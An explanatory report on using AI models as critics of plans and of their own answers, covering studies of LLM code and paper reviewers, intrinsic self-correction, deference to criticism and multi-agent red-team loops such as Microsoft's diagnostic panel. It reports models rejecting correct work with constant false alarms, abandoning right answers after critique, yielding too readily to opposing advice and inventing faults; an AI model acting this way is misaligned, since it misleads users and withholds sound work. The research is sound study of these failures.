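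Across 12 models, reviewers rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs. The best reviewers, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged about 97% of designs correctly, so constant false alarms are not inevitable.

The standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by a short reason. Mahmud varied the order and the kind of reasoning for the three models that gained most from a different prompt: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. The table gives their average accuracy.

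| | Verdict first | Reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Short reason | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Step-by-step check of the design | 72.2% | 86.7% |

Asking for a careful check made no useful difference when the verdict came first, even though the replies were about three times as long. Putting the reason before the verdict helped by itself, and combining it with the request for a careful check helped most. In one verdict-first reply, Gemma approved a design and then explained that the circuit did the opposite of what the specification required. Mahmud found 15 such contradictions, and asking for the reason first resolved all of them correctly.

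A drop in false alarms is less useful if the model is simply approving more designs. GPT-4.1's false alarms fell from 67 to 22, but its missed bugs rose from 2 to 10. GPT-4.1 mini's false alarms fell from 61 to 21, and its missed bugs rose from 3 to 16. Gemma's false alarms fell from 44 to 18, while its missed bugs stayed at 4.

Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these figures, rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 for Gemma and from 1.9 to 2.2 for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for GPT-4.1 mini, from 1.9 to 2.0. Mini had mostly become more lenient, which was an improvement overall because it had been rejecting more than half of all correct designs. However, a team for which a missed bug is very expensive might prefer the stricter version.

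Most of the stronger models changed little, probably because they already reasoned at length before answering. Other studies suggest that the benefit depends on the task and the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the reasoning before a verdict generally made AI judges worse, though a few top models did as well or slightly better without it on difficult comparisons. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), three models checked factual claims, and switching whether the reasoning or the verdict came first changed their accuracy by no more than three percentage points. One model's verdict was fixed almost immediately, whichever order the prompt requested.

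*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence that fits least well. Two fairly small models judged whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate method in five of eight settings, and judges that wrote the critique first were stricter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. They measured accuracy by agreement with three stronger models, which may themselves be wrong.

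The content of the reasoning may explain part of the disagreement. Under Mahmud's prompt, the model had to check what the design does, which could lead to either verdict. Under a failure-first prompt, the model lists only faults, so everything it writes before its recommendation counts against the plan. The office manager could ask the assistant to work through the plan's figures and assumptions, then list the faults it found, then give its advice. None of these experiments compared that order with an ordinary failure-first prompt.

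A model can also correctly reject a design but cite a fault that isn't there. Mahmud had two models check the explanations behind 1,309 correct rejections. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation labelled false. About 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy designs and explained the defect correctly in only 41%. A critic that rejects nearly everything will reject most bad plans, but someone who follows its explanation may repair the wrong thing.

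### Real faults in good work

Reviewing scientific papers is closer to giving advice about a plan, because reviewers write several objections and nobody can run the paper to see if it works. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 machine learning papers. A language model checked each alleged flaw against the paper and labelled it invalid if the reviewer had made it up, misread the paper or asked for something unreasonable.

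About 3.6% of the flaws reported by a system called Reviewer2 were invalid, compared with about 16.2% for CycleReviewer. The true rates are probably higher, since the checking model tended to accept objections, especially generic ones. In one review, Reviewer2 listed a missing explanation of computing requirements as a flaw, although the paper reported training times for several settings.

These rates are much lower than the false alarm rates in some of the code reviews, but they measure something different. A code reviewer raises a false alarm when it rejects a correct program, but an objection to a paper can be valid without being a reason to reject it. The rising price of coffee beans was likewise a valid objection to the café, but not a reason to reject it.

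Reviewer2 found 64% of the known serious flaws, while the human reviews found 31%. This result partly reflects how Phan and colleagues built the list of known flaws. They included every valid flaw that any reviewer had raised, so a system that raises many valid objections adds to the list and gets credit for finding them. Reviewer2 still found many problems that the human reviewers had not mentioned.

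However, the AI systems' scores barely differed between papers that conferences accepted and papers they rejected. Human reviewers found a larger share of the serious flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by 4.9 percentage points, though some difference is expected because their reviews had influenced the decisions. But an author would learn little from an AI system's long list of flaws about whether the paper was good enough to publish.

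### When most warnings are false

The value of a warning also depends on how many of the plans are bad. In an invented example, a critic reviews 100 plans, 20 of them bad, and flags 80% of the bad plans and 40% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound plans | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The critic catches most of the bad plans, yet two in three of its flags are false. There are four times as many sound plans as bad ones, so even a lower rate of flagging produces more false alarms than correct ones. In general:

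share of flags that are correct = b × h ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of plans that are bad, h is the share of bad plans flagged and f is the share of sound plans flagged. The same critic would be correct in two flags out of three if half of the plans were bad, but in only one out of ten if five in 100 were bad.

Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of good and bad items, so they can make a critic's warnings look more trustworthy than they would be in everyday use. With Mahmud's standard prompt, GPT-4.1 rejected 98% of buggy designs and 59% of correct ones. Half of the designs had bugs, so about 63% of its rejections were right. If only a fifth had bugs, about 29% would be right at the same rejection rates.

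A flag still carries some information, because it raises the chance that a plan is bad from 20% to 33%, and its absence lowers that chance to about 8%. But a prompt that requires five faults for every plan flags all 100, so the presence of faults no longer helps the reader tell good plans from bad ones, and the reader has to judge how serious each fault is.

If each flag takes an hour to investigate, the reader spends 32 of 48 hours on sound plans. After enough false alarms, they may start skimming, which makes the 16 correct warnings much less useful. Some software projects have already reached this point. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, permanently closed their reward programme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. HackerOne, a company that runs such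 programmes, paused another in March 2026 because people could not keep up with the volume.

A reader who trusts every flag would drop 16 bad plans, but also 32 sound ones. If every bad plan loses the same amount and every sound plan gains the same amount, this helps only when a bad plan loses more than twice what a sound one gains. That may well be true of signing a five-year lease with one's savings, but it is unlikely for a weekend of selling coffee from a market stall, where a failure costs little and may teach the owner something.

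The reader can also check a flagged problem instead of dropping the plan. If the assistant doubts that the street has enough customers, the office manager can do her three-day count before deciding. If the doubt was a false alarm, she loses only the time she spent counting and can still open the café.

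## Whether a model can catch its own errors

The office manager can check the assistant's warnings about her plan before acting on them. But when the assistant criticises its own advice, it often rewrites the advice straight away, and she may read only the final version. If the criticism was wrong, a worse answer may have replaced a better one without her knowing.

In intrinsic self-correction, a model criticises and revises its own answer without outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term to distinguish this from revision based on external feedback, such as a test result. The longer failure-first prompt asks for intrinsic self-correction when it tells an assistant to attack its own proposed solution.

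### Noticing, locating and repairing

To correct itself, a model has to detect that something is wrong, find the error and repair it without damaging the rest of the answer. Suppose the assistant leaves out the office manager's living expenses and calculates that her café needs 114 customers a day. It may not flag 114 as wrong. It may flag the figure but attribute the error to the price of coffee. Or it may add the living expenses but drop the cost of ingredients and arrive at 93, which is even further from the correct figure of 144.

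Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. Models generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even in clear-cut cases. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was, the models corrected it well enough to improve their results on five reasoning tasks. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models also had trouble locating the error in a student's solution, even with a correct solution to compare it with.

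### Counting gains and losses

Revision can turn wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones. Its effect on accuracy is the difference between the two:

new accuracy = old accuracy + share of answers changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, also writes the change in terms of how good the first answers were:

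change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Here a is the accuracy before revision, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a is 90%, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so revision improves accuracy only if r is more than nine times h.

Two of Zhang's results show how much this matters.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | Llama-3.1-70B, reading comprehension |
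|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 17% | 89% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 35% | 35% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19% | 5% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with so many right answers. An assistant that usually gives good advice could have the same problem, even if it is a fairly good critic.

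Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on up to three kinds of question, and revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. When 11 models revised the same first answers to reading questions under five different instructions, all five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers spoiled more additional correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. A failure-first prompt doesn't have to tell the model to change its answer, but "attack your answer and then correct it" comes close to doing so.

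A system could avoid some of the damage by revising only doubtful answers. Zhang trained filters that use only the first answer to determine whether it should be revised. On reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised everything but rose to 86.0% with a filter. On a causal reasoning test, however, another model stayed at 56% with its filter and would have reached 84% by revising everything. Zhang describes the filter results as exploratory.

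### Early failures

The first careful tests of intrinsic self-correction were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in that test often looked relevant, and being asked to review an answer may have led the model to pick a different one.

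Earlier studies had reported gains, but some of them had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The model in those studies could not change a right answer to a wrong one, so the loss term in the formula was zero. In practice, this stopping rule can't be used without already knowing the answers.

Other gains from revision came from poor first prompts. In one writing task, the revision request spelled out requirements that the original request had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original request, the first drafts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Someone whose assistant keeps overlooking their budget may therefore do better to state it at the start than to ask for criticism later.

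*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), also found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct their own errors in general tasks, although it worked in a few tasks that were unusually well suited to it. The main obstacle was producing good feedback, which fits the finding that models fix errors more easily than they find them.

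### Answers that are easy to check

Newer models do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models on logic puzzles, difficult reasoning questions and word games. Averaged over the models, revised answers were significantly better than first answers on every benchmark. The researchers chose these tasks because a second attempt seemed likely to help, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier conclusion about tasks in general.

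The largest gains came on logic formulas. The model has to make each letter true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. A very small formula might have three conditions:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

Suppose the model first makes A true and both B and C false. It can then check the conditions one at a time. The first holds because A is true, but the second fails because A is true and C is false. The check shows that the answer is wrong and where. Making C true repairs the second condition, and the third still holds because B is false. If the repair had broken the third condition, another check would have shown that too. Checking a proposed solution remains simple even for long formulas that are extremely hard to solve.

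The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show the difference between these formulas and multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a benchmark of hard reasoning problems.

| | Logic formulas | Multiple-choice reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before revision | 75.6% | 35.0% |
| Changed from wrong to right | +17.9 points | +12.75 points |
| Changed from right to wrong | 0 points | −13.25 points |
| Accuracy after revision | 93.6% | 34.5% |

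On the formulas, Haiku corrected about three quarters of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones. On the reasoning questions, it corrected about a fifth of its wrong answers but changed more than a third of its right ones to wrong. A quarter of its answers had switched between right and wrong, but its accuracy barely changed, so the overall score alone would suggest that the criticism had almost no effect.

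The two tests also used different instructions. For the formulas, the model only revisited its answer, while for the reasoning questions it wrote a critique before revising. The written critique might have caused some of the losses. A comparison within BBEH avoids this problem because all its tasks used the same procedure. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easily a model could check an answer to each type of task. Self-correction tended to help more on tasks rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65) and on tasks that required more reasoning (0.54). On tasks rated low on both measures, such as recommending a film, performance improved little or got worse.

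This may also help explain why criticizing a finished plan worked for the strongest models in the simulated kitchen, where the instructions gave them specific hazards to check for.

Haiku's results in the word game Codenames show what can happen without a clear check. In the game, one player gives a single-word clue to help a partner pick several target words from a larger set. A good clue for "bank" and "bridge" might be "river", but other clues could work nearly as well. When Stav and colleagues asked Haiku to reconsider its clues, it changed them in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. This is over-revision, in which a model replaces a workable answer after a critique. The other four models improved at the same game. A model that changes nearly everything when asked to reconsider is probably reacting to the request more than to the quality of its answers.

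### Overlooking an error in its own text

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting the same error in either the model's own reply or the user's message. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model has to continue a reply of its own that already contains "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. A model that corrects the user but not itself must have had the knowledge to correct the error.

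The blind spot measures the gap between the two:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message)

On school maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error came from the user and 65.5% when the error was in the model's own reply, which gives a blind spot of 33%. Across three sets of problems, from simple sums to real errors in long solutions, 14 open models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%.

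Tsui then added one word after the error and let the model continue. An objection or correction often follows "But" in ordinary writing, so adding the word makes the model more likely to produce one. On the school maths problems, adding "But" raised average accuracy from 18.3% to 61.1%, and "Wait" raised it to 79.6%. Across all three sets, "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The words contain no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to make many of these corrections.

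This is encouraging for failure-first prompts, because "list what could be wrong" might trigger the same ability. However, all of these answers contained an error, so the scores don't show how often "But" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, as models often did in the experiments on revision.

Most of the errors were also planted, not made by the models themselves. When Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and presented them as coming from the user, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model tends to make mistakes where it lacks knowledge or the task is hard for it, so moving its text into the user's message often won't help. The 64.5% figure measures how differently models treat planted errors, not how many everyday mistakes they could fix.

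Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. Some were slightly better at correcting an error when it was in their own reply. Tsui attributes this partly to their training texts, which contain many examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while the ordinary training sets contained almost none. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

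Even so, reasoning models rarely correct a wrong answer by continuing to reason. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a possible answer to maths problems. More than 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These checks took up between 17% and 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%.

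The two results are compatible. Tsui planted errors that the models could often recognise, while Kang and colleagues studied the errors left after a model had reached an answer. By then it may have caught its easier mistakes. Training on examples with more checking made models more accurate, but Kang and colleagues found that nearly all the improvement came from better first answers.

### Reviewing the work in a fresh session

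A user can keep a model from treating a text as its own by opening a new conversation and pasting in only the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, March 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Song planted five errors in each and had the same model review them under four conditions.

| Type of review | What the reviewer could see | Errors found | Reports that matched an error | F1 |
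|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Separate session with background | The original request and the work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | The whole conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the two columns before it, and would be 100% for a reviewer that found every error and reported nothing else. The second review in the original session tests whether looking again helps, and the separate session with background tests whether knowing the original request does.

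Reviewing in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but its small lead over a single review in the original session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over both. Song withdrew part of that claim after finding that the ranking varied between runs and that the records of one run might not be genuine model output. A fresh session therefore seems most worthwhile when the assistant has already reviewed its work once.

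Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the fresh reviews were in English and those in the original session were in Korean, like the documents. The English reviews may have scored lower because they were compared with Korean descriptions of the errors, but the model may also reason better in English.

No method found as many as a third of the planted errors. Fresh reviewers caught 48% of factual errors, but only 19% of important omissions and 13% of errors where something would not work in its intended setting. The last two kinds are closer to the faults that matter in a plan. About two thirds of the problems these reviewers reported matched no planted error, though some may have been real mistakes Claude made when writing the documents.

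### Holding on to an answer and giving way to criticism

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's first answer affects whether it reconsiders. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then asked again with advice from an invented second model. They told the model how accurate this adviser was, and either showed or hid the model's first answer.

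Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers studied most closely, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and 32.5% when it could not. With the answer visible and no advice either way, it never changed. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence, although this gave it no new information about the city. When the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model, showing the answer made no significant difference to how often Gemma changed it (33.2% compared with 31.3%). The model's tendency to keep a visible answer therefore seems to depend on treating that answer as its own.

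Yet the same model gave too much weight to anyone who disagreed. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. Bayes' rule, which sets out how far evidence should change a belief, gives:

new confidence = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should become less sure but keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. Here, that would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch to the answer less likely to be right. Opposing advice still had about twice the proper effect when the first answer was visible. Advice that agreed with the model had close to the proper effect.

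In tests by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o tended to stick to its first answer but also to give in too easily to criticism. These tendencies explain how an assistant can defend a mistake until someone objects, then give up a sound answer just as easily. They push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. When the first answer was hidden, the model no longer favored it, but bad criticism swayed the model more. The advice in these tests appeared to come from another model, so a list of faults that the assistant writes itself may have a weaker effect.

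A model's stated confidence also depends on who seems to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, which appeared either as the model's own reply or in the user's message. Depending on how the researchers asked for confidence, the average was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

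Moving the answer into the user's message also improved calibration. But the models were overconfident overall, so, as with GPT's code reviews, lower confidence estimates could have improved calibration without making the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What this means for advice

Advice about leaving a job has no answer key, unlike the questions in most of these experiments, so nobody can count how often revising it makes it better or worse. The second answer may look better to the office manager simply because it follows a criticism.

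An experiment with a more open task suggests that convincing self-criticism may achieve little. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, without copying from existing tests. Three of the eight also judged the results. After being told which of its questions had failed, each model explained why, wrote itself advice and tried again.

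The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of failed second attempts had the same kind of fault as before. This happened even though the judges, not the models, had to detect that something was wrong. Models marketed for their reasoning improved no more than the others. The judges agreed only moderately with people, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, an assistant could sensibly explain that it had ignored the office manager's budget and then ignore it again in the revised plan.

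She can get more out of self-correction by using it on what the assistant can check. It can recalculate the 144 customers a day from her figures, confirm that the plan spends no more than her savings, and make sure that the lease in the recommendation matches the one she described. As with the logic formulas, each check can show where the error is and whether the repair worked. She needs external feedback, such as her count at the nearby cafés, to find out whether the street has that many customers.

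She should also save the first answer. She can then ask the assistant to name the exact statement that is wrong, give its evidence, and leave everything else unchanged. If it can't identify an error, she should use the first answer. A total rewrite after a vague criticism looks more like Haiku's behaviour in Codenames than like a correction.

She could test whether the criticism is useful by starting two new conversations with the same facts, one containing advice to sign the lease and the other advice to wait. If the assistant reverses the advice both times after criticising it, the request to criticise is probably causing the change.

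Who she says wrote the advice may also matter. If she stays in the original conversation, the assistant may defend the advice as its own. If she pastes it into a new one and calls it "my plan", the assistant may defer to her. She could say that someone else wrote it and that she has no view yet. On the questions about cities, the model stopped favoring its first answer when Kumaran and colleagues credited that answer to another model.

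## How a red-team agent fits into a multi-agent workflow

When the office manager pastes her assistant's advice into a new conversation and asks for faults, she is running a multi-agent workflow by hand. She chooses what to include in the second conversation, takes its objections back to the first, judges whether the advice or the objections are right, and decides when to stop. Developers who build a red-team agent into software have to write a rule for each of these decisions.

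### The parts of the loop

The loop below is one illustrative set of rules. Real systems leave out or rearrange some of its parts.

```
plan = proposer(request, facts)

repeat at most twice:
    objections = red_team(request, facts, plan)
    for each objection:
        reply   = proposer(plan, objection)
        result  = run(objection.test), if affordable
        verdict = adjudicator(plan, objection, reply, result)
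    if no verdict is "upheld": stop
    plan = proposer(plan, upheld objections)

return plan and any objections still open
```

The proposer writes the plan and should list its assumptions alongside it, because the red-team agent has little to attack if they are left unstated. The proposer also needs permission to answer "don't do this".

The red-team agent receives the request, the facts and the plan, but not the proposer's reasoning or the earlier conversation, because a reviewer that first reads a persuasive case for the plan may adopt it. Withholding too much leads to mistaken objections. If the landlord has already agreed to an early exit and the agent doesn't know, it will object that the tenant has no way out of the lease.

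The red-team agent's instructions should be to try to show that the plan fails, and to return an empty list if it finds nothing that would change the decision. Requiring a set number of faults would add filler to what it passes to the rest of the workflow.

Each objection needs a form that somebody else can check. For the café, one might look like this:

| Part | Objection |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the café closes early, she will still owe the remaining rent |
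| Evidence | The plan describes a five-year lease at $4,500 a month and no right to leave |
| Severity | Ruinous: closing after four months would leave $252,000 to pay |
| Test | Read the termination clause in the lease |

If the clause lets her leave after a year, the objection is still correct, but the most she could owe after closing in month four falls to $36,000. She could not have discovered this from a reviewer that wrote only "the lease is risky."

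Models can get the severity of a defect wrong even when they are right that it exists. In *Refute-or-Promote*, a process for checking suspected software defects, reviewing agents lowered the severity score in eight of the nine cases measured. Tests can also be wrong, as when one in the same project picked up its own activity instead of the software's and so confirmed a defect it had not detected.

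The proposer then concedes the objection, disputes it or asks for the test. This step can catch false alarms before anyone changes the plan. It works badly if the proposer gives in to every objection, as models often do under criticism. Requiring the proposer to quote the fact that answers the objection, or admit that there is none, makes it less likely to give in needlessly or dismiss the objection without evidence.

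An adjudicator decides which objections count. It can be a program, a person or another model, but it should not be the proposer, which may defend its own work, or the red-team agent, which has instructions to find fault.

With several red-team agents, the adjudicator also needs a rule for handling disagreement. The invented critic from earlier flags 80% of bad plans and 40% of sound ones. If two such critics make independent mistakes and either can veto a plan, they reject 96% of bad plans and 64% of sound ones. If both have to object, they reject 64% of bad plans and 16% of sound ones. When 20 plans in 100 are bad, about 27% of the plans rejected under the first rule are bad, compared with half under the second.

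The better rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how readily the models approve outputs. *Refute-or-Promote* cites work by Jain and colleagues in which AI judges accepted 96% of good outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of bad ones. With those judges, letting a minority veto an output worked better than combining the verdicts of 14 models. With the harsh code reviewers described earlier, a veto would probably make the results worse.

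The loop stops when the adjudicator upholds no objections, or after two rounds. It shouldn't run until the critic is satisfied, because a critic told to find faults may never be. But with any fixed limit, a revision made after the last round goes unreviewed. The system should at least check that this revision fixed the upheld objections and left the rest of the plan unchanged.

With five objections per round, two full rounds take 25 model calls instead of one. Handling each round's five objections together cuts the total to nine, but a strong objection may then influence how the adjudicator assesses a weak one.

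### Before the plan, before the action or at the end

Developers can run the red-team agent at different points in the work.

| Placement | What it can examine | At the café | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a plan exists | The goal and known ways of failing | Ask whether she needs to own a café to get what she wants | The list may stay general |
| Between plan and action | A specific plan, before anyone has spent money | Check the lease before she signs | Important facts may still be missing |
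| Gate on finished work | The result itself, including how it performs | Inspect the finished shop before it opens | Most of the money has gone |

A red-team agent that runs before the plan is written has the best chance of questioning the premise, because there is no draft to defend yet. But its list is only useful if the items on it are good. In the planning puzzles described earlier, asking models to list constraints first did not reliably improve their results.

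A critic is well suited to reviewing a plan before the agent acts on it when the action would be hard to reverse. PreFlect's reflector reviewed plans at this stage, and it helped most when it had a list of past errors. Reviewing every small action is harder to justify, because the critic that did this in the planning puzzles didn't improve the results. For the office manager, one careful review before signing the lease is more useful than a debate about each item on the menu.

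A gate makes most sense when the finished work is easy to test and rejecting it does little harm. Software often meets both conditions, which may be why so many experiments with critics use software. Reports to a program's maintainers are good candidates for a gate, because holding back a doubtful one does the sender little harm and saves the maintainers a lot of checking.

### A role, a separate instance or another model

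A developer can also have one model play both proposer and critic within a single prompt. This arrangement costs the least to run, and the critic has all the facts. But it also has all the proposer's reasoning, and an instruction to ignore that reasoning doesn't remove it from the context window. The developer cannot easily tell whether the critic examined the plan or just produced typical-sounding criticism.

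Using a separate instance of the same model as the critic lets the developer control what the critic reads. It also makes the exchange easier to inspect, because the critic's input and output are separate from the proposer's. But as the tests of fresh-session review showed, a separate instance does not reliably find more errors than a single review in the original conversation. It also has the same training as the proposer, so it has the same gaps in its knowledge.

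A critic built on a different model may catch errors that the proposer's model misses. In *Refute-or-Promote*, a critic from another company's model family reviewed claims after the other reviewers had finished. It rejected about five claims that had passed every other check, roughly 3% of all rejections. In one part of the project, it also found mistakes in three of 19 proposed repairs that the first model family had approved.

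Additional agents from the first family had missed those mistakes, which suggests that the change of model mattered. But the project did not compare the two kinds of critic in a controlled test, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A different model can also be worse. *Refute-or-Promote* cites a study in which sampling one model repeatedly beat mixing several models by 6.6%, although that study combined answers and did not test critics. Using a second supplier also sends the user's data to another company, which matters if the plan includes someone's savings and salary.

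### Microsoft's panel of doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, short for MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, is a detailed example of a critic played inside one model. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, had a single model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses.
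- Dr. Challenger acts as devil's advocate. It looks for anchoring, which means clinging to an early impression, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After discussing the case, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. The Challenger therefore speaks before the panel acts on each plan. It is told to propose a test that could refute the leading diagnosis, which is similar to the last row of the objection form above.

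The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The system started with a few sentences about the patient and had to request everything else from a second model that held the case file. If the file had no result for a requested test, that model made up a plausible one. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published answer. The results below are for OpenAI's o3 and use estimated prices for visits and tests.

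| Version | Correct diagnoses | Medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Five-doctor panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, the ordinary panel produced a statistically significant saving on tests, but its gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, and weaker models tended to gain more. Running the model cost only about $0.15 per case, so in medicine the cost of a critic comes almost entirely from the tests it adds or prevents.

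Microsoft published a newer study in *Science* in October 2026. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese column on the results, the panel raised GPT-5's accuracy on the difficult cases from 78.9% to 83.2% and cut the estimated medical cost from $8,409 to $5,430. Generalist doctors working alone with reference materials got about 36% right, though such cases would normally go to specialists or a team.

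The panel helped some models far more than others. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that GPT-5.5 rose from 72% to almost 87% on the difficult cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%. On a second set of cases, from emergency departments, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel, and GPT-5 barely improved. Perhaps first impressions are more often right in ordinary emergencies, leaving the panel less to correct.

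None of these comparisons isolates the effect of Dr. Challenger, because each one adds or removes the whole panel, changes its budget or combines several panels. The short baseline prompt also contained little beyond instructions for asking questions and ordering tests, so the gains could come from any of the other roles or from the fuller instructions.

The evidence for the Challenger comes from reading transcripts. Where the panel and plain o3 disagreed, Nori and colleagues found that the panel often sought contrary evidence and changed course, while o3 seemed to stick to its first idea. They credit both Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger for this. In their main example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser early and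 got it right for $795. But Dr. Hypothesis, not Dr. Challenger, raised the possibility of a poison in the hospital.

A full transcript shows more clearly what the Challenger contributes. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The panel's leading diagnosis was an immune disorder, with the rare Erdheim-Chester disease second. Dr. Challenger remarked that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester, then agreed to a cheap blood test for the immune disorder. The test came back normal, the panel reversed its ranking, and Dr. Test-Chooser added X-rays of the leg bones, one round after the Challenger had mentioned bone involvement. However, Erdheim-Chester was already on Dr. Hypothesis's list, so the panel might have reached that diagnosis without a devil's advocate.

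A fair test would run the same panel with and without the Challenger and allow both versions the same amount of text for reasoning. It should also include healthy people. Every patient in the 2025 cases was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the panel would find a disease that wasn't there. A critic that keeps raising other diagnoses might do well on rare diseases and badly on ordinary headaches. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the 2026 simulations also did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients talk to the system while doctors assess them independently.

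PreFlect comes closer to isolating a critic's effect because it tests the same agent with and without the reflector. But the reflector also rewrote the plans it objected to, so the gain combines the effects of criticism and revision.

### Reviewers with orders to reject

*Refute-or-Promote* gives its critics a much harsher job than Dr. Challenger's. Abhinav Agarwal developed the process alone, over a 31-day campaign to find defects in security software, compilers and the written standard for the C++ programming language. The proposals are claims that a defect exists, and the red-team agents attack them, so a successful critic clears the software of the alleged defect.

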